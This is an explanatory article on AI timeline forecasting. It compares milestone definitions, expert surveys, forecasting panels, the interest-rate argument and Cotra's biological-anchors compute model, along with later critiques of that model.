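# Forecasting when transformative AI arrives, and what "countries of geniuses in datacenters" would mean

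## What is being forecast?

AI timelines are estimates of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability or effect. The umbrella term for what they forecast is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research in 2027, while others do not expect machines to match people at most work until the middle of the century or later.

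Forecasters disagree about the pace of progress, but many of them are also answering different questions. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who publish AI research (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). One question was about when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another was about when every occupation would become fully automatable. These conditions are nearly the same, yet the median dates were 2047 and 2116, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). When people are asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning roughly AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most cognitive work, they each have to pick a milestone, and that choice alone can move the answer by decades.

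### The milestones

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, has mostly replaced the term AGI with several narrower milestones. The table lists four of these and the two from the AI Impacts surveys in rough order of difficulty.

| Milestone | What the AI must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Code so well that a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
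| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Do AI research so well that a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the world's best human researchers working without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Perform at least as well as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Full automation of labour | Take over every human occupation completely |
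| Superintelligence | Do virtually all cognitive tasks much better than the best humans |

The wording for the Automated Coder comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The short descriptions are based on more exact tests that the group wrote for its 2025 model. An AI counts as an Automated Coder if a present-day company could remove all its human coders, give the AI 5% of the company's computing power, and work as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. A Superhuman AI Researcher must pass that test and also have research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. Using 1% of the company's computing power, it must match a staff in which every researcher is as good as the best one. An AI that writes flawless code for badly chosen experiments would therefore be an Automated Coder but not a Superhuman AI Researcher.

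The test for TED-AI concerns the wider economy rather than the AI company. Given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company, the system must be able to fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. It only has to be able to do any tenth of these jobs at once, using half of the country's AI-relevant computing power. A superintelligence must exceed the best human by twice as much as the best human exceeds the median professional.

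The order in the table is approximate because HLMI covers *every* task, which on a plain reading includes plumbing and surgery, whereas TED-AI and superintelligence concern cognitive work. A superintelligence could exist for years before anyone built the robots needed to automate all labour.

Surveys define HLMI differently, so their forecast dates for it are not directly comparable. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, defined HLMI as machines doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, reissued as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), required only that a machine could carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was.

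Transformative AI does not have a fixed place in the table, because the term describes consequences. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave two definitions for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In the looser one, transformative AI "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". The more detailed one accepts any of the following:

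- AI that could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- AI that could do, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or over half of all wages.
- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of the transition.

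Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be broader than AGI, HLMI or superintelligence. An AI that transformed one or two sciences and was useless elsewhere could qualify. But this breadth makes the term harder to apply. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would be, and some writers use the phrase for smaller changes, on the scale of electricity. Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, conceded that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it.

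The term "AGI" is closest in meaning to TED-AI. The AI Futures Project used "AGI" to mean TED-AI when it charted how its views had changed. Other writers apply the term to less capable AI, so a forecast of AGI is of little use without its author's definition.

Nobody can observe these milestones yet, so forecasters follow quantities they can measure now. Effective compute is the computation used to train a model multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year, so ten times the computation with algorithms ten times as efficient is a hundredfold increase. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks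 into one score, and Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. Forecasters must still judge what level of any of these measures corresponds to a milestone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say they do not know which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

### Amodei's "powerful AI"

Much of the public debate about short timelines concerns a milestone from outside this list. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. He dislikes the term AGI, which he finds imprecise and burdened with science fiction and hype, and writes of "powerful AI" instead. In October 2024 Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, gave it six properties:

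1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write difficult software from scratch.
2. It has every interface open to a person who works remotely, from text and video to mouse, keyboard and internet access. Through these it can order materials, direct experiments or instruct people, and it does so with more skill than the most capable humans.
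3. It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and completes them autonomously, asking for clarification where a good employee would.
4. It has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
5. The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although slow software or the physical world may hold them back.
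6. The copies can work separately on unrelated tasks or together as human colleagues do, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular work.

He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The definition requires both a level of ability and enough hardware to run many copies. A system smarter than any Nobel laureate but so expensive that its owner could run only a few hundred copies would not meet it.

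In January 2026 Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeated the definition and added a thought experiment. He asked readers to imagine being a national security adviser who learns that a literal country of geniuses will appear in about 2027. It has "say, 50 million people", all much more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist, and it can take ten cognitive actions for every one the rest of the world takes. The 50 million is an illustration that Amodei did not derive from a count of chips. His own forecast was less definite than the scenario. He saw a "decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years and a "very strong chance" within the next few, but allowed that it could be considerably further off. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) dropped much of that hedging and described his "strong belief" that the world will face the country of geniuses within a year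 or two. Fortune (2026) stayed closer to the essay, saying that such systems "may materialize" that soon.

People could still disagree about whether a given system meets this definition. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, restates it as checkable claims. On this reading, powerful AI could run AI research with virtually no human help, at least as fast as human researchers would. It could do nearly all the remote scientific work of any single company or laboratory in most relevant fields. It could also automate the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs, with enough copies to do perhaps a quarter of that work in America at once. Powerful AI in this sense would be close to TED-AI in ability, but with more copies running.

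### Capability, use and effect

A forecast may give the date when a capability first exists in a laboratory, when people use it widely, or when it shows up in output and employment. Years could separate these dates, but news reports often treat them as one.

New capabilities appear first inside AI companies. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford on AI companies' unreleased models, which are more powerful than anything the public can use. An outsider might therefore learn of a milestone months after a company reached it. Redwood Research similarly says that public evidence for checking Anthropic's prediction could lag if the company does not release its best systems quickly.

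Wide use then depends on cost, computing power, law and habit. A system could pass the TED-AI test even if half of the country's AI hardware could do only a tenth of its remote jobs. A forecast of TED-AI before 2028 therefore doesn't imply that office work will disappear by then.

Effects on output can take longer still. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines the defeat of most diseases within 5-10 years of powerful AI's arrival. He explains the delay with an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so more pilots add little once it has run out of planes. Intelligence also depends on other things, and these become the limit when intelligence is abundant. Cells take time to grow, and particle physicists lack data that only a bigger accelerator could supply. Chaotic systems are hard to predict, clinical trials must meet legal requirements, and physical laws cannot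 be broken. He expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time, for instance through laboratory methods that replace animal experiments. In January 2026, according to Axios, he put the capability one to two years away and the disruption of jobs one to five years away.

Karnofsky's two definitions differ in this way. AI that *could* perform most of the world's jobs meets the detailed definition as soon as it exists, but meets the looser one only once the transition happens. People concerned with AI risk sometimes add other dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes the arrival of a capability and its physical impact from a "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer change the course of events. That point could come before most people notice any change in their work.

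### How to read a forecast

A careful forecast spreads probability over many years. The figures below are an invented example for a milestone that a forecaster thinks could arrive from 2027 onwards.

| Period of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 14% | 34% |
| 2029 | 11% | 45% |
| 2030 | 9% | 54% |
| 2031 | 7% | 61% |
| 2032 | 5% | 66% |
| 2033–2035 | 9% | 75% |
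| 2036–2040 | 8% | 83% |
| 2041–2060 | 10% | 93% |
| After 2060 or never | 7% | 100% |

The mode, or most likely single year, is 2027. The median is 2030, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%. This forecaster could truthfully name 2027 as the most likely year while giving it only a 20% chance. Quoting only the mode in a headline makes the forecast sound much more aggressive than it is.

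The two figures differ because the distribution is skewed to the right, since arrival can come very late but not earlier than now. If the forecaster grows more doubtful, raising the last row from 7% to 30% and shrinking the others in proportion, the mode stays at 2027 but the median moves to 2033. Real forecasts can be far more skewed. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave coding automation a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project attributed part of the long tail to slower growth in computing power and human research labour in later years, which makes each further step take longer.

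Some predictions don't include a probability. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research could not tell whether this meant better than even odds or merely a substantial chance, and assumed about 50% for the sake of argument. Redwood's own estimate at the time was 6%. If powerful AI didn't arrive by then, it would be hard to judge how bad Anthropic's forecast was, since even events correctly given a 50% chance fail to happen half the time.

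Many forecasts are also conditional, usually on there being no deliberate slowdown. Suppose the table above carries that condition, and the forecaster sees a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out arrival before 2031. The chance of arrival by the end of 2030 is then 0.75 × 54%, or about 40%, and the unconditional median falls later than 2030. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if there was no deliberate slowdown. They had moved their dates much earlier after METR reported on the pace of AI progress inside Anthropic; in August the most bullish of them had given even odds of reaching that milestone before 2029. Eight days after the update, Mowshowitz put the chance for 2027 somewhat under 50%. Lifland and colleagues also call for an industry-wide pause, and if companies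 or governments took that advice, a later arrival would not show that the forecast had been wrong.

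## What do surveys, panels and markets say?

The most direct way to estimate when AI will reach a milestone is to ask people who work on AI, as AI Impacts has done four times since 2016. Forecasting panels put similar questions to a wider mix of people, including some with strong prediction records. Interest rates may also indicate when people expect transformative AI, because those who expected an economic upheaval would save and borrow differently today.

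### The AI Impacts surveys

The first survey went to everyone who had published at NIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, in 2015. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 researchers replied, or 21%. The fourth survey went out in December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report by the Hungarian financial outlet Portfolio, the invitations went to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied (2,052 people), and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed those they had invited by mistake.

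Survey respondents estimate when two milestones will be reached. HLMI concerns every task, and the full automation of labour concerns every occupation. Respondents are told to assume that science continues without major disruption. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast for each milestone reaches 50%.

| Year of survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
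| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Some accounts give 2059 instead of 2060 for the 2022 survey. The difference probably comes from rounding, since AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* stated the result as 36.6 years from the time of asking.

The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT was released between those two surveys and is an obvious candidate for the cause, though the surveys can't isolate its effect. By the end of 2024 the expected wait was 18 years, down from 45 in 2016.

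Some of the movement could reflect a change in who answered. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a separate survey of some of the 2016 participants, conducted in late 2019. Their combined date for HLMI had moved later, from 2062 to 2076, although the group was small and the change was not statistically significant. But forecasts for several nearer milestones had moved earlier over the same period.

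The low response rate could bias the results if people with strong views about AI are more likely to reply. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts compared response rates across groups of researchers and found that most were similar. This suggests little bias from the characteristics it could check, but it doesn't show whether researchers' opinions affected who replied. In October 2025 Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argued in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underrate the method.

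The surveys choose whom to invite based on published papers, which is a harder problem to fix. Leading AI companies now publish less at the conferences the surveys draw from, and Portfolio reports that the 2024 sample probably includes too few of their researchers as a result. These researchers see unreleased models first, but they also have a financial interest in AI's success, so adding more of them would not necessarily improve the forecast.

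The 2024 answers were also given more than 18 months before publication, and some already look too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. An AI appears to have solved one of those in September 2026, although mathematicians have yet to formally validate the proof. The 2042 date is therefore best read as what published researchers thought at the end of 2024.

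### Why similar questions give different dates

In every survey, respondents predicted that full automation of occupations would come decades after HLMI. It should come no later than HLMI, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation.

The gap is smaller at the early end of the forecasts. In the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of being feasible by 2027 and full automation the same chance by 2037. That ten-year gap grows to 69 years at the 50% mark. The early date for full automation has barely changed since the 2016 survey, when respondents gave it a 10% chance within 20 years, or by 2036.

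The organisers say they do not know why the gap is so large, but they think differences in definition and wording may contribute. The word "occupation" may make people think of particular jobs, such as surgeon or judge, and of everything that might keep a human in them. "Every task" is more abstract and may bring fewer obstacles to mind. Respondents received either the HLMI question or the one about occupations, so they did not have to reconcile the two answers.

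The results don't show which date the researchers would change if someone pointed out the conflict. They might move the date for machines doing every task later than 2042, or the date for machines doing every job earlier than 2098. Quoting only one of these dates as "what AI researchers expect" leaves out an answer that differs by 56 years.

The way the survey asks for a date also matters. AI Impacts uses two forms of each question:

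- In the fixed-probabilities form, respondents name the year by which a milestone will have a given chance of being feasible. For example, they might say that the chance will reach 50% in 2045.
- In the fixed-years form, respondents give the chance that the milestone will be feasible by a given year. They might be asked about 2045 and answer 30%.

The surveys ask some questions about the probability of an event by a fixed year and others about the year in which its probability reaches 50%. People tend to give answers that imply later dates when the year is fixed, though someone with settled beliefs would give the same forecast either way. Asking for the 50% year may suggest that it will come reasonably soon, while a fixed year lets a doubtful respondent simply give a low probability. The surveys combine both kinds of answer, so the published median is partly a compromise between them.

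The result also depends on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. As Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, an analyst must fit a continuous curve to each set of three points and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement. If a respondent gives a milestone only a 20% chance by the latest year in the question, the year in which their forecast reaches 50% depends entirely on the shape of the fitted curve. This matters most for distant milestones such as full automation.

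The second step can move the date even if the analyst knows each person's curve exactly. In this invented example, three researchers disagree about a milestone:

| Researcher | Median year | Chance by 2040 | Chance by 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2035 | 80% | 90% |
| B | 2040 | 50% | 60% |
| C | 2100 | 5% | 6% |
| Average | 2058 | 45% | 52% |

The middle researcher's median is 2040, while the average of the three medians is 2058. AI Impacts instead averages the probabilities for each year and takes the year when that average passes 50%, which is about 2044 here. All three dates summarize the same opinions. AI Impacts' method usefully keeps the whole range of views in the combined forecast, but its 50% date may not match the typical respondent's view.

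### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) questions the same people repeatedly, so it avoids some of the problems of comparing different samples. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers, members of the public, and superforecasters, who made unusually accurate predictions in earlier geopolitical tournaments.

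Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 the panel answered a question about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines it as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

1. It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The comparison is with human performance in 2025.
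2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

A footnote on the same page describes AGI differently, as a commercial system that beats *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That sets a higher standard of ability and has no limit on cost, so secondary accounts can differ depending on which passage they follow. The institute gives the two conditions above when it presents the result.

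The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most LEAP panelists would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century, a condition that news reports can easily drop by saying "experts expect AGI by 2050". With an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century, the overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which happens in about 2057 on a straight line between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065. These results are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

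The LEAP experts gave a later date for AGI than the AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave for HLMI, even though LEAP's milestone is easier and its experts answered more than a year later. LEAP's AGI does not need to do physical work and can cost five times as much as a person, while HLMI must do everything more cheaply than a person. The LEAP group includes many economists and policy specialists, who may be more doubtful than people who build AI. The framing effects described above could also explain some of the difference, and the published figures don't show how much each explanation contributes.

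LEAP also asked how large AI's effects will be, using a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Experts on average gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 9 or 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave about 32%. These estimates are close to direct forecasts of transformative AI.

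It also fits poorly with the AGI forecast, where the expert figures imply only about a 20% chance that the panel will recognise AGI by 2039. Many experts may believe that AI could change the world that much without passing the AGI test. The two figures are also not quite comparable, because one is an average across experts and the other comes from medians.

Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the average level that experts expected rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the average for superforecasters rose from 7.50 to 7.89. These are the same people, so a change in the sample cannot explain the rise. Still, 74% of them stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

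### Who decides when AGI has arrived?

LEAP's question is whether most panelists will *agree* that AGI exists. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 might answer 2045 if they think experts will argue for five years about whether it has arrived. LEAP is also a three-year project, so the panel that would settle the question in 2050 is hypothetical.

The Forecasting Research Institute misreported answers to this kind of question in an earlier round. It asked what share of panelists would eventually choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI in 2030. A panelist who answers 25% for rapid progress expects a quarter of the panel to choose it, which is different from giving rapid progress a 25% chance of happening. A panelist could be almost certain of moderate progress and still expect the panel to split. The institute revised its report after readers pointed out the error,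 according to the comments on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

In the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that a single judge, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. Superforecasters' answers in LEAP imply a chance of at least 40% by that year. The questions differ, but the size of the change suggests superforecasters have become much less sceptical.

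Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, uses fixed tests instead. Its question on "weakly general" AI requires one system that can pass a Turing test, do well on a mathematics exam and a test of language understanding, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Its question on the first general AI system requires a tougher Turing test, strong results in coding and academic subjects, and the ability to assemble a complicated model car when connected to a suitable robot. Neither question requires the system to be able to hold a job. An AI that automated most office work but could not control a robot would not meet the second question's criteria, so the forecast date for that question may depend as much on progress in robotics as on progress in cognitive work.

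Surveys that define AGI less demandingly can produce very near dates. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Cybernews described AGI as a system that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the respondents, 22.3% said it already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and another 19.4% within three to five years, which puts the median at three to five years away. That date deserves little weight because the sample is small and little is known about how Cybernews chose it.

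### The argument from interest rates

Unlike survey respondents, investors can lose money if their forecasts are wrong. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in January 2023 that long-term real interest rates, which are rates after subtracting expected inflation, should show whether investors expect transformative AI.

If people expect to be much richer in twenty years, they have less reason to save now and may want to borrow against their future income. If they expect a catastrophe to kill them, they also have less reason to save. Lenders then demand a higher return, so real interest rates should rise whether investors think advanced AI will go well or very badly. Share prices are harder to interpret, because AI could increase profits while higher interest rates made those future profits worth less today.

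A simple version of the standard economic model expresses this as:

**r = ρ + θg + δ**

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, and *g* is the growth rate of consumption. The parameter *θ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they become richer, and *δ* is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would make savings useless.

If *ρ* is 1%, *θ* is 1 and there is no risk of catastrophe, ordinary growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, while growth of 10% gives 11%. If investors were sure that 10% growth would begin in ten years, a 30-year loan would cover ten years at 3% and twenty at 11%, for an average of about 8%. With ordinary growth and a 5% yearly chance of catastrophe, the rate would also be about 8%. Investors who gave these outcomes only a modest chance would push rates up by less.

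Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from the low long-term real interest rates at the time that markets were not pricing in either kind of transformative AI within the next 30 years. This could be evidence for long timelines, or markets could have been wrong, in which case investors who believed in short timelines could profit.

But that profit may be difficult to collect. An investor who bets on higher rates could wait years for other investors to change their minds. If that happens only when the transformation starts, the money may come too late to be useful, because everyone is already rich or no one is alive to spend it. This weakens the usual assumption that well-informed traders will correct a mistaken price. A small group with good reasons to expect AGI soon may also have too little money to move the government bond market.

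People may instead save more as a precaution if they expect AI to enrich its owners while making their own skills worthless. That would push interest rates down. Government borrowing and central bank policy also affect rates, so a rise would not prove that investors had begun to expect transformative AI, particularly if companies were borrowing heavily to build datacenters at the same time.

Interest rates respond to expected growth and risk, and many people expect even very capable AI to have modest effects on growth. Ezra Karger and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about several scenarios for AI progress. Even in the fastest scenario, in which AI approaches AGI by 2030, only the AI industry specialists expected economic growth above 4% a year, according to Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* Investors who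 agreed with the other groups could believe that AGI was close and still see little reason to demand much higher rates.

AI researchers have been more willing to link capable AI to rapid change, though over a longer period. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, the median respondent gave an 80% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Low interest rates are evidence that investors did not widely expect such a speed-up soon, but much weaker evidence about when HLMI will exist.

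### The forecasts side by side

The dates below answer different questions, so averaging them would not produce a better forecast.

| Source | Date asked | Definition | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | 2023 | HLMI: machines do every task better and more cheaply | Science continues without major disruption | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, reported by Portfolio | December 2024 | HLMI, as above | As above | 2042 |
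| AI Impacts, reported by Portfolio | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | As above | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations, at up to five times the cost | Most panelists agree before 2100 that it exists | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | As for the experts | As for the experts | 2047 |
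| Cybernews, reported by Playtech | October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | None reported | About 2029–2031 |
| Long-term real interest rates, as read by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish | January 2023 | AI brings very rapid growth or catastrophe | Investors act on what they expect | No date, but not within 30 years |

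## Can a date be derived from computing power or base rates?

Surveys give a date without the reasoning behind it. Some forecasters have tried to derive one by estimating how much computation it would take to train transformative AI and when a developer could afford it. Others ignore the details of the technology and look at how often people succeed at something after decades of failure.

### The biological anchors

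The best-known calculation from computing power is in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked when someone could afford to train a single model that would be transformative once many copies of it were running. She measured the computation needed for training in FLOP, where one FLOP is one basic arithmetic operation by a computer. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of the time, took roughly 10²³ FLOP to train.

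Nobody knew how much computation a transformative model would need. Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into producing it. That question has several defensible answers, which she called biological anchors. For each anchor, the table gives the median requirement, assuming 2020 algorithms, and the probability she assigned to that anchor.

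| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, learning from episodes of seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | About 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, episodes of hours to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
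| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, episodes of weeks to years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

A 2022 summary by Epoch AI gives slightly different medians for the short and long horizons, 10³² and 10³⁷.

The lifetime and evolution anchors are direct counts of computation. Cotra estimated that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 10²⁴ FLOP over the billion seconds to age 32. She raised this about a thousandfold, partly because AI models already needed far more data than a person takes in, and a further adjustment brought the median to 10²⁸ FLOP. For evolution, she assumed that 10²¹ creatures with nervous systems like a nematode worm's were alive at any time, each performing 10,000 FLOP per second. Over the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, this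 totals 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The remaining anchors use the brain to set the size of the model, and then calculate the cost of training it:

**Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α**

*F* is the computation the model performs per subjective second, the time in which it takes in as much information as a person does in one second. *H*, the effective horizon, is roughly how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether a change improved it. *K × P^α* is the number of training episodes, which rises with the number of parameters, *P*. Cotra's central values were 10¹⁶ for *F*, ten times her figure for the brain, and 3 × 10¹⁴ for *P*. With *α* at about 0.8, doubling the parameters raises the number of training episodes needed by about 74%.

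She was least sure of the horizon, meaning how long each training episode lasts. If a model needs 20 trillion episodes of 30 subjective seconds each, training takes 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If each episode lasts a subjective year, training takes about a million times as much. The estimate therefore depends on whether a model can learn to carry out long projects from short exercises.

The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but cuts the parameters to 750 million. Cotra was sceptical of it, partly because a mouse's genome is about as large as a human's. If genome size set the cost, a developer could have trained a model to pick up new video games quickly for about $2 million, but nobody had done so.

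She also lowered the probability of any requirement that companies could already afford. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game *StarCraft II*, took about 10²³ FLOP and roughly $1 million. If a few times that much computation had been enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it. This adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

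### From a requirement to a year

Three trends bring a fixed requirement within reach. Epoch AI summarizes Cotra's assumptions as follows:

- **Hardware prices:** The cost of a given amount of computation halves about every 2.5 years, until it has fallen a millionfold.
- **Algorithms:** The computation needed for a given result halves every two to three years, down to a floor that depends on the anchor.
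- **Willingness to spend:** After a rapid rise to 2025, the budget for the largest training run doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

Together these make effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year after 2025. For each year, Cotra estimated the largest training run anyone could afford and the probability that transformative AI would require no more compute than that. This put the probability of transformative AI at about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. The remaining 22% includes the 10% for "none of these", because she assumed that such a large requirement would rule out transformative AI this century.

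In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median date for transformative AI to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She now thought a model able to automate most AI research would be enough to start the transformation, and could learn this work from short training episodes. She had also found that her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 was nearly ten times too low.

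### Which inputs proved wrong?

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) found that Cotra's report came close on spending and hardware prices but badly underestimated algorithmic progress. She assumed algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch AI later estimated about 200%, or a threefold gain each year. Because of this and some smaller errors in the same direction, she projected that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. The 3.6 presumably includes the rapid rise in spending that she expected before 2025.

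Cotra's main evidence on algorithms was a study of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The computation needed to match it halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two to three years because she thought progress on a narrow test would overstate progress towards transformative AI. The adjustment went in the wrong direction because, by Alexander's account, researchers had already found the easy savings on such an old task, while much larger gains remained at the frontier.

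Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* also pointed out that most of her effort had gone into the 2020 requirement and relatively little into the growth rates. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that using single values for the growth rates instead of ranges made her forecast overconfident. Ranges would have put more probability on early dates. The report gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as the median forecast in 2026.

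Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole method in an essay that Alexander reviewed in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). Yudkowsky did not trust the anchors, and he expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Engineers could build an aeroplane in 1920 but not in 1900, and extrapolating a steady trend in efficiency would not have predicted the change. If existing methods would not produce transformative AI until the 2050s, he argued, researchers would probably find better ones before then.

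Karnofsky replied on his blog in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but thought the method could still bound the date. He argued that if training one enormous model would work by some year, a cleverer approach could only make the date earlier.

But Cotra had treated the results as more than a bound, writing in the *Two-year update* that they had been close to her overall view at the time. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) charged that Open Philanthropy had reached its dates by invalid reasoning and let them control its funding. Saying that the report only set an upper limit does not answer this charge, because a funder that plans around an upper limit will tend to act too late. Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late, but the new approach he expected has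 not appeared so far, and deep learning still accounts for the progress.

### Why growth matters more than the anchor

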